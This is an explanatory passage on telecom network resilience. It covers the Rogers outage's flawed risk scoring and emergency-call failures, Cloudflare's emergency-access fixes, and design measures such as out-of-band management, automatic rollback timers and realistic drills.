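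Rogers deleted the filter in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade that it had initially rated as high risk. Its scoring program lowered the rating after each success, and by the sixth phase the change counted as low risk, so it needed no laboratory test or senior approval. In a staged release, an operator installs the same model on more controllers, so earlier successes are evidence about that model, but the phases at Rogers were different changes, and five successes were very weak evidence about the sixth.

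Emergency calls also failed because the radio masts kept transmitting after the core network went down, so many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to a competitor's network to call for help. A fallback controller that keeps a cell on the air without a working connection to the core could prevent phones from switching in the same way.

Rogers has since built a management network physically separate from the one carrying customers' traffic, and connected its operations centre and other important sites through other companies. In *Telecom* (2024), the CRTC concluded from the review that these and other measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

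Cloudflare had a milder version of the problem in November and December 2025, when its own security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed. By May 2026 it had created backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised using them on 7 April. Previously only a handful of people had emergency access, which slowed repairs but left fewer accounts for an attacker to steal. Wider access therefore needs safeguards, such as separate emergency accounts for each isolation group and an alarm whenever someone uses one.

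In the example network, the operator should be able to reach each group through another company's network or by satellite, and should store the last good model at each site so that a rollback doesn't require a download. Each site can also use a timer that returns the controller to its previous version unless an engineer confirms a change within, say, 15 minutes. If the change cuts off the engineer, no confirmation arrives and the controller rolls back. Xona Partners found that Rogers had not set up this kind of automatic rollback on its routers, though it was unclear whether it would have helped with the routers that caused the flood.

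Rogers's emergency drills before the outage did not reveal the missing backup connections or the shortage of SIM cards. Xona Partners recommends drills that go beyond talking through a scenario. A stricter test would disconnect engineers from the operator's own network and have them roll back one isolation group.
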